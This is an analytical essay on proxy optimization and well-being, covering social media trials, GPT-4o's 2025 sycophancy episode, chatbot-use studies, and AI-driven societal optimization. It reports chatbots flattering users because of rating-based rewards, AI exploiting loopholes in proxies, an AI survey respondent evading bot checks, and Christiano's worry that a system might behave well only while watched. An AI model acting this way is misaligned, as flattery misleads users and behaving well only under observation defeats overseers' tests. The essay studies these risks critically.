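None of these experiments measured life satisfaction. The closest large test is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. One group stayed off for six weeks, while the control group stayed off for only the first week.

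The people who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram for longer scored 0.041 better. The Facebook effect would move someone from the median to just above the 52nd percentile. The magazine Reason (2025) objected that the Instagram result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, which is a fair reason to trust it less.

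The Facebook improvement seemed to come from people over 35, and the Instagram one from women under 25, though Allcott and colleagues describe these subgroup results as exploratory. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm, because people who leave a platform lose everything on it, including friends' messages. The benefits of leaving may also have been unusually large because the experiment took place in the weeks before a bitter election.

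Each participant left the platform while almost everyone else stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied how a platform's value to a user changes when other people leave too. Suppose a student would want $50 to give up TikTok for a month while her classmates kept using it, because she would miss their jokes and plans. By the usual economic measure, TikTok is worth $50 a month to her. But she might also pay $20 for everyone, including her, to be without it. She is then $20 worse off than she would be if nobody had TikTok, and she keeps using it only because everyone else does.

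Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with American college students, using real money. TikTok and Instagram had positive value by the usual measure, but negative value once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use them. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*.

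Engagement data cannot reveal this kind of trap. A student who would pay to be rid of TikTok may open it as often as one who loves it, and a system optimizing for engagement would treat them the same way. The result resembles competition for positional goods, such as houses near the best school.

College students may be more influenced by what their peers use than older adults are. They may also overestimate how much better life without TikTok would be, since another app would probably take its place. Both possibilities cast more doubt on how large the trap is than on whether one can exist.

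### Young people's life satisfaction

Social media is a leading suspected cause of the fall in young Americans' ladder scores. In the World Happiness Report, Helliwell and colleagues find that the average score of under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell by 0.86 points between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. In 85 of 136 countries, however, under-25s became happier. Young people in the four countries also reported more sadness relative to other regions, so the whole fall is unlikely to be explained by people rating their lives more strictly.

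A survey of 15-year-olds in 47 countries partly supports the case against social media. Heavy users were less satisfied with their lives than light users, and at very high rates of use the link was stronger for girls. The University of Oxford's *World Happiness Report 2026 shows a complex global picture of social media* (2026) says that those who used it for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied, ahead of those who did not use it. Adolescents average two and a half hours a day, by one estimate.

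In Latin American data, people who used platforms built for keeping in touch were happier, while heavy users of platforms with algorithmically selected content tended to be less happy. This fits the idea that engagement ranking is part of the problem. Oxford's summary reports that natural experiments and studies that follow people over time also link social media to lower well-being, and concludes that heavy use appears to be contributing to the decline in English-speaking countries and Western Europe.

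The main objection to blaming social media is that young people use it about as much in countries where their satisfaction rose. In Latin America, young people use it heavily and have high well-being. Helliwell and colleagues find stronger links between use and satisfaction in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but not strong enough to account for the large falls there. The 47-country survey also didn't include any of the four countries with the 0.86-point fall. Unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online, which a survey taken at one time cannot rule out.

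The fall is also very large compared with plausible individual effects. If half of young people had become heavy users, and people were affected only by their own use, each heavy user would have had to lose about 1.7 points to lower the average by 0.86. That is nearly three times the drop that losing a job caused among Germans in the early 1990s. If leaving Instagram changed ladder scores as much as it changed the emotional index, the gain would be about 0.08 points, a tenth of the fall.

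Both calculations leave out what social media may do to a whole group. A teenager who never opens Instagram may still lose out if her friends stop meeting in person, and one of them deleting the app would do little to change that. Six weeks may also be too short to repair a friendship. The total effect could be larger than the experiments suggest, but no study has measured it.

Heavy use probably explains part of the decline, especially among girls, but something that differs between countries must explain much of the rest. One possibility is students' sense of belonging at school. For girls in the United Kingdom and Ireland, going from a weak to a strong sense of belonging was associated with four times the gain in life satisfaction of going from high to low social media use. Across the 47 countries, it was six times the gain. These are correlations too, and happier girls may find it easier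 to feel they belong. The results still give governments a reason not to rely on social media bans alone.

### How user ratings made ChatGPT flatter people

Chatbot developers can train on approval more directly than feed developers can, because users can rate each answer. Developers usually train a model to raise a score that combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

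Suppose an honest answer has a quality score of 0.8 and a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer has a quality score of 0.6 and a 90% chance. If the reward is the quality score plus 0.2 for a thumbs-up, the honest answer has the higher expected reward, 0.90 to 0.78. If a thumbs-up adds 0.6 instead, the flattering answer has the higher expected reward, 1.14 to 1.10. Training then moves the model towards flattery, although nobody asked for it and quality still has more weight than approval.

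Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. An OpenAI update made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

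OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. These changes included the ratings and adjustments to how the model used memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

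The update passed most of its tests before release. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. The users with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial with users could not have been a good safeguard, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If training teaches a model to please people, a test of whether it pleases people will show the problem as an improvement. Hospitals face a similar risk when they use patients' ratings both to reward doctors and to check whether care has improved.

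OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday, after early use, including user feedback, made the problem clear. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when users seem to like the new version. The withdrawal shows that a company can act against a popular feature, though OpenAI did so only after public release.

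### What sycophancy does to people

Sycophancy continued after that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. When people asked for general advice, human advisers endorsed the asker's action in 39% of cases, and the models endorsed it far more often. The paper reports an average gap of 49% across its three sets of questions, apparently in percentage points.

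One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The Decoder describes an example from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

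Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenged them. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

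The effects were larger in the two other experiments, where participants imagined themselves in conflicts in which the Reddit forum had found them at fault. Telling people that the advice came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not protect them from its influence, and making its tone less friendly did not help either. Warning labels are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

These experiments measured intentions after a single conversation, not what people did later. They also compared an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one, without a neutral adviser, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. In the experiment with real conflicts, some participants may have been right not to apologise. This is less of a problem for the imagined conflicts, because other people had already judged them.

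Because users prefer sycophantic answers, a developer who optimizes for high ratings or returning users would have a reason to choose the chatbot that made people less willing to mend their relationships. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to correct this and propose that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release.

### Trials of longer chatbot use

A single conversation cannot show whether a chatbot improves someone's life. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

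On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also spent less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so people whose social lives were getting worse may have used ChatGPT more.

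Comparing the voices comes closer to testing engaging design, because the researchers assigned them at random. People assigned the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than people assigned text. They were also slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who spent the same amount of time using text. This is some evidence that a warmer chatbot can help.

However, comparing people who talked for the same length of time would miss any loneliness the expressive voice caused by making people talk longer. Comparing everyone assigned the expressive voice with everyone assigned text, regardless of how long they talked, would include that effect. The advantages of voice also faded at high levels of use.

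People assigned to discuss personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who had open-ended conversations. A developer who tracked only one of these outcomes could therefore make the other worse.

A 2026 trial by Ibrahim and colleagues instead varied sycophancy and followed people for three weeks. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) reports that people given the more sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their in-person interactions and were more likely to return to the chatbot. Because the trial assigned the chatbots at random, this is better evidence of harm than the link between heavy use and loneliness in the four-week trial. The trial included a group without AI but mainly reported how the sycophantic chatbot compared with a neutral one, so it is more useful for deciding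 which kind of chatbot to build than for judging whether people are better off without one.

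## What the record predicts when AI optimizes for whole societies

A developer can withdraw a chatbot that flatters people. It would be much harder to reverse course if governments and companies used AI for most of their decisions, such as which rules to keep, whom to hire and where to invest. No society has gone that far, so predictions have to draw on what institutions and smaller AI systems have done. The usual argument for worry has four premises:

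1. Societies make many decisions by proxies, such as GDP or hospital waiting times.
2. The proxies omit things that people value.
3. AI systems search harder for ways to raise a score than officials and firms do.
4. People are slow to notice the damage and change the proxy.

If all four are true, AI could raise a society's indicators for years while people's lives got no better, or even got worse.

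### How well the evidence supports each premise

The best-supported finding is that proxies omit things people value. Bristol's waiting-time targets did not cover follow-up appointments, and GDP did not measure the job security that Chinese workers lost.

Institutions clearly use proxies to make decisions, but whole countries do so less consistently. Chicago's schools and England's hospitals tied careers to scores, whereas national governments also answer to voters and courts. Automation might make governments depend more on scores, because a system that learns by trial and error needs some measure of success. But language models can follow instructions in ordinary words, so automation may not have this effect.

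AI systems search very hard when a computer can score each attempt, as the experiments with reward models showed. A computer can score 24 million answers, but a government can try far fewer tax systems. An AI system would therefore have to test most policies in a simulation, and a hard search would favour policies that score well because of the simulation's errors. The pressure should be greatest on scores that an institution can raise with text or data alone, for example by reclassifying a patient, and weakest on scores that rise only when someone performs surgery.

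Correction has been fast in some cases and slow in others. OpenAI began withdrawing an update that made its model flatter users three days after completing the release. The World Bank took about three years to correct the China ranking that its staff had altered in 2017.

How fast people correct a proxy matters more when AI speeds up the search for loopholes in it. Suppose officials find two new loopholes in a target each year, and auditors take three years to close each one. About six loopholes are then open at any time. If an AI system finds 20 a year, about 60 are open. To keep the number at six, auditors would have to close each one in about three and a half months. Auditors can use AI too, so the outcome depends on whether AI speeds up finding loopholes more than closing them.

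### An AI tool with a number to hit

The US government has already used AI to pursue a crude target. In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut costs and rules. According to internal documents that *The Washington Post* described that July, DOGE aimed to abolish half of about 200,000 federal regulations within a year of his inauguration, and had built an AI tool to help select them. The housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had misread some rules and wrongly identified them as going beyond the law. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

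Abolishing a pointless form adds as much to a count of abolished rules as abolishing a fire-safety standard. People chose that target, but the tool let them pursue it faster than staff could carefully read the rules. The case is good evidence that AI can help people pursue a bad proxy faster, but it doesn't show that people's lives got worse, because the newspaper did not establish how many of the decisions took effect.

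### What each explanation of flat satisfaction predicts

Suppose AI doubles output per person. If everyone's income doubled too, and satisfaction rose with income as it does between poor and rich countries, average satisfaction would rise by about 0.5 points. The table shows how this result changes under different explanations of the flat American trend. The effect sizes are only illustrative.

| Assumption | Change in latent satisfaction | Change in survey average |
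|---|---|---|
| Nothing cancels the gain | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Comparison cancels 80% of it | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| People grade their lives 0.4 points more strictly | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| A fifth of people lose their jobs, and the rest fear losing theirs | About 0 | About 0 |
| Half of the extra output never reaches households | +0.3 | +0.3 |

If life satisfaction depends mainly on how people's incomes compare with others', AI would do more good by giving people things they compare less, such as better health and more free time, than by raising everyone's pay.

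If people adapt to higher incomes, an AI boom would raise life satisfaction only while growth stayed fast. If they judge their income against what they earned three years earlier, growth of 2% a year adds a constant 0.04 points to satisfaction, and growth of 10% adds 0.20. When the boom ended and growth returned to 2%, satisfaction would fall by 0.16 points, although people would be far richer than before the boom.

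If rescaling dominates, the gain is real but surveys miss most of it. A government that trusted its surveys might then restrict a technology that was working. It could also overlook real harm during a crisis, because people who lower their standards may report that little has changed. The survey average rises by 0.1 under both rescaling and comparison, so to tell them apart, governments would also need evidence that does not depend on the answer scale, such as rates of illness and suicide.

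If social harms have the largest effect, the result depends on jobs, trust and distribution. The job-loss row is based on two assumptions. The first is that each person who loses a job loses 0.6 points of satisfaction, as in Germany in the early 1990s, which lowers the average by 0.12. The second is that fear lowers everyone else's satisfaction by 0.5 points, which lowers the average by another 0.40. Together these losses cancel the gain. The loss from fear is a guess, but a loss of this size is plausible because satisfaction fell by 0.71 points in China while output grew rapidly.

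### Who gets the extra income

The economist Betsey Stevenson, one of Easterlin's best-known critics, is more optimistic about growth. Her National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) chapter, *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at intellectual work. She argues that higher incomes raise satisfaction even in rich countries, with no clear point at which the effect stops. But the gain depends on who gets the money, because an extra dollar adds less satisfaction for someone who already has a lot of money.

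Suppose ten people each earn $50,000 and AI doubles their total income. If they share the increase equally, average satisfaction rises by 0.49 points, again using the difference between rich and poor countries. If one person gets the whole increase, her income rises elevenfold, but average satisfaction rises by only 0.17 points. This calculation leaves out the effect of comparing incomes, which would make the other nine less satisfied than before.

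Stevenson warns that a fair share of the gains may also arrive late. In Britain between about 1760 and 1840, output per person grew while workers' real wages stagnated or barely rose. A typical person born at the start of this period stopped working before the new machines had made people like them better off. Britain eventually corrected this with factory laws, schooling and organized labour, but many workers did not live to benefit. She thinks the same could happen with AI if a few companies capture most of the early gains.

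### What happens to people without jobs

How stopping work affects people depends heavily on whether they chose to stop. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) compares unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and other groups to see how automation might affect people. The four researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI, but their findings are not especially reassuring.

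In some studies, unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but their daily moods are about as good because they have more free time. A society that measured only daily mood could miss most of the damage. Job loss also harms health. Danish workers who lost their jobs when plants closed had 79% higher mortality that year, and still had 11% higher mortality 20 years later.

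Retirees also live without paid work, yet more than 90% of them in large American surveys are satisfied with their lives. The 20% to 30% who feel they were forced to retire do worse, and more closely resemble the unemployed. In a German study, unemployed people's income and daily routine hardly changed when they reached retirement age, but they became more satisfied, presumably because they no longer felt they ought to have a job.

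This makes it hard to extrapolate from today's unemployment. A British study found that being out of work hurt people less when their partner, others in their household or many people in their region were also out of work. If AI replaced almost all workers, the stigma might fade and the loss per person might be smaller than 0.6 points. If it replaced a fifth of workers, the stigma would probably remain, and people who still had jobs might feel less secure.

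Chan and colleagues conclude that governments should give people real choices about work, protect their incomes and support other sources of purpose. In some studies of older adults, one or two hours of volunteering a week was enough to bring benefits. But retirees usually have careers behind them and pensions they feel they have earned, while a 25-year-old who has never been able to find work has neither.

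Marinescu argues in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* that governments can replace lost income more easily than lost meaning. She cites a trial of guaranteed income as evidence that extra money does not necessarily improve well-being in the long run. She also expects many physical jobs to survive for some time because replacing them with machines would cost too much. Even so, people forced to move from office work to physical work could face long periods of unemployment and lower pay.

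AI may also threaten the jobs people like most. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of estimates for the same 417 occupations. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. In the 2023 estimates, which covered language models, this pattern had weakened or reversed. These are estimates of which tasks AI could affect, so they do not show that employers will replace teachers or therapists, and AI might only take over their paperwork.

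People who keep their jobs may not have much less work either. Stevenson compares office AI with household appliances, which at first led families to expect cleaner homes and more elaborate meals. American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Similarly, if AI lets an analyst write a report in one day instead of five, her manager may ask for five reports.

### When people can no longer fix the proxies

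Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives the best-known argument that correction could eventually fail. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the harder goals they stand for. For example, he distinguishes improving someone's reported life satisfaction from actually helping them live a good life.

Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A system can try thousands of messages and keep those that persuade a voter, but it cannot learn in the same way whether the voter's choice will lead to the society she wants. AI therefore makes measurable goals much easier to reach, while people's own reasoning about goals that are harder to measure has less influence.

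At first, people notice the problems and improve the proxies. If a police force suppresses complaints to make crime look lower, for example, people can survey victims instead. As the economy grows more complicated, people need AI to find and fix such problems, but that AI is also pursuing something easy to measure. Eventually, systems that benefit from the old measures resist large reforms. People do get richer for a while, so even experts disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

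The early part of this account fits the record. Facebook, for example, replaced one proxy with another and then protected the new one. The later part has no precedent. A reviewer called the post light on concrete details, and the post does not establish that people would lose the ability to check outcomes. Patients would still know whether they had been operated on, however complicated the hospital's software became.

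Donald Hobson thinks Christiano's gradual decline is too mild. In a comment on *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), he argues that most goals that are easy to measure would lead to something far more extreme if a system pursued them hard enough. He sees no sharp line between cutting crime through education and cutting it by rewiring people's brains. An outcome that extreme would require a system with enormous power and no legal or physical limits, so his argument is a weak guide to what a city's crime-prediction software would do.

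### When institutions no longer need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason why institutions might stop trying to correct course. People influence the economy and the state by voting, buying and going on strike, but also because institutions need their work. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken.

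GDP might not reveal the change. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. Suppose GDP doubles from 100 to 200, but all of the increase goes into data centres that serve other AI systems. Households would still consume 70, now 35% of the total, but the economy would appear to boom because GDP counts new data centres as investment. A separate figure for household income would show the problem, and the UN group's dashboard includes one.

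The Gulf states offer a partial test, since oil has long paid for much of what their governments do. Chan and colleagues report that Gulf citizens in secure public jobs have tended to be satisfied with their lives. After oil prices fell in 2014, some governments cut subsidies and often responded to protests with repression. This fits the idea that people can live well with little power to defend what they have. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but remains a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that rules in place before AI replaces workers could matter a great deal.

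*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a serious gap, because workers who lost their jobs could still vote for some time, and companies would lose customers if households had no money. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to overcome such resistance, because firms and countries that hold back will fall behind. Their argument is therefore much stronger if countries cannot agree on common limits.

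### Growth as the goal

O'Neill and colleagues think the underlying problem is an economy that pursues endless growth, and they believe AI built within it will pursue growth too. They belong to the post-growth movement, which wants rich countries to stop treating GDP growth as a goal. They propose aiming for "enough" in several areas at once, such as health, housing and carbon emissions, without pushing any of them to an extreme. They would also limit AI's energy use, put leading AI companies under collective, not-for-profit ownership and use the gains from AI to guarantee people jobs.

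Their case rests partly on the claim that extra income does little for well-being once people's needs are met, which Stevenson's evidence contradicts. The long-run trends are too imprecise to settle this. An economy that rewards growth is also weak evidence that an AI system will pursue it, since developers do not train chatbots to raise GDP. The link through company revenue is more convincing, because developers do train some products to raise engagement.

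Aiming for "enough" reduces the pressure to keep raising a score. But institutions can game a threshold too, as England's ambulance services did with their eight-minute limit. Not-for-profit ownership would not remove the problem either, because the ambulance services, Chicago's schools and the World Bank were all not-for-profit.

O'Neill and colleagues also acknowledge that AGI might understand people's needs better than current institutions do. If so, it could help a society choose better goals as well as pursue bad ones.

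### How AI could improve the measures

AI can already fill gaps in official statistics. In 2016, Neal Jean and colleagues trained a system to estimate local wealth from satellite images in five African countries. Its estimates accounted for up to 75% of the differences between places, and the images cost far less than a household survey. Such estimates could reach a government years before some of the UN group's indicators do.

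AI can also make false reporting harder. An audit office could use it to check every school or ministry each month, with methods like those that exposed cheating by teachers in Chicago and exaggerated GDP growth. Schools and ministries might use AI to make false data look more natural, so the office would still need some evidence that they cannot alter, such as a supervised retest.

A government could ask people directly what they want instead of inferring it from clicks or income. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI system that read people's opinions on divisive questions and drafted statements the whole group might support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Such a system might help a government decide how to weight the indicators on a dashboard, although people can agree on a statement more easily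 than on a budget.

What people say they want is a poor guide if the system asking them also shapes their wants. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that AI can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. A system that shows people luxury holidays all year and then asks what would make them happier will probably hear about holidays. So whoever runs the consultation should not control what people see the rest of the time.

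AI threatens ordinary surveys too. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks that online surveys use to detect careless or automated answers. Someone who wanted to raise a town's satisfaction score could submit thousands of contented replies with such a system. Statistical offices can guard against this by choosing respondents themselves and interviewing some of them in person, but they would lose some of the speed and savings that AI offers.

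### Remedies that optimize well-being

Jonathan Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, proposed that companies build measures of well-being into their AI systems. A company would choose a measure with the people its product affects and use it to judge managers, train the system or both. It would then check the results and adjust. Stray's two main examples were Facebook's turn towards "well-being" and YouTube's use of surveys that asked viewers how satisfied they were.

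At Facebook, researchers found evidence of harm but managers decided whether to act on it, which shows where this process is weakest. Stray did not settle how such changes would affect a company's business. His process would be safer if an outside body ran the final check and could require changes.

Ruan and colleagues go further and propose a measure called Return on Flourishing, which is:

(flourishing afterwards − flourishing before) / resources invested

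Flourishing in this framework covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Surveys are slow and expensive, so it adds indicators that organisations can follow in real time, such as sickness absence and participation in community groups.

Employers could game these indicators in familiar ways. They could reduce sickness absence by making people afraid to stay at home when ill, or measure flourishing just before a change, while staff were anxious about it, so that their relief afterwards looked like an improvement. The formula would also credit an AI system with gains that would have happened anyway, though Ruan and colleagues separately call for comparison groups. Dividing by resources favours small projects. One that adds 2 units of flourishing for $1 million scores twice as high as one that adds 10 units for $10 million.

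Their safeguards are better than the formula. They would approve an AI system only if it had a positive return, kept every area of flourishing above an agreed threshold and caused no unacceptable loss to any group. The result would also have to hold under other reasonable weights and be at least as good as that of any feasible alternative. In their hypothetical example, a company would have to redesign an AI system that raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, because workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work.

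Much would depend on who set the thresholds. If workers rated their autonomy 8 out of 10 and the threshold was 5, the rating could fall nearly three points without crossing it. The ban on unacceptable losses might prevent that, but only if someone other than the employer decided what was unacceptable. One of the paper's three co-authors works for WTW, a company that advises employers, so independent researchers should run the first trials.

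Ruan and colleagues have not tested the framework, and they warn against using it as a ready-made reward for AI. Yet they also suggest adding flourishing to the score that AI systems maximize, and giving it more weight as AI advances. Using the framework's indicators in an annual review is much safer than using them as a training reward. A review with comparison groups and separate results for each area could catch problems that a profit figure would miss. In training, the indicators would come under far more optimization pressure, and people would lose an independent way to tell whether training had worked.

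### Where AI differs from officials and managers

The recorded cases of gaming involve people, who respond to rewards and punishments. An AI system may exploit a loophole without gaining anything from it, because training favoured whatever raised the score. Threatening it with dismissal would achieve nothing, but developers can retrain it. They can also test the same system on thousands of simulated cases before a hospital uses it, which nobody can do with a manager. Christiano warns that such tests could fail with more advanced systems, because a system that sought influence would have a reason to behave well while people were watching.

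Replacing staff with AI could also remove a safeguard, since it was World Bank employees who exposed the altered *Doing Business* data. If an AI system had produced the ranking, there might have been nobody who knew about the problem and felt obliged to report it. A complete log of the system's actions could partly make up for this if someone outside the Bank could read it.

AI could also cause many institutions to fail at once. Suppose each of 150 hospitals has a 2% chance of responding to a target as disastrously as Stafford did. If their managers decide separately, about three hospitals will fail, and a regulator can spot them by comparing them with the rest. If all 150 follow the same AI system, there is a 2% chance that they all fail together, leaving the regulator no healthy hospital for comparison. One update could repair all of them, but only after someone noticed the problem. A health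 service could keep some hospitals on a different system, or under human management, to preserve a comparison.
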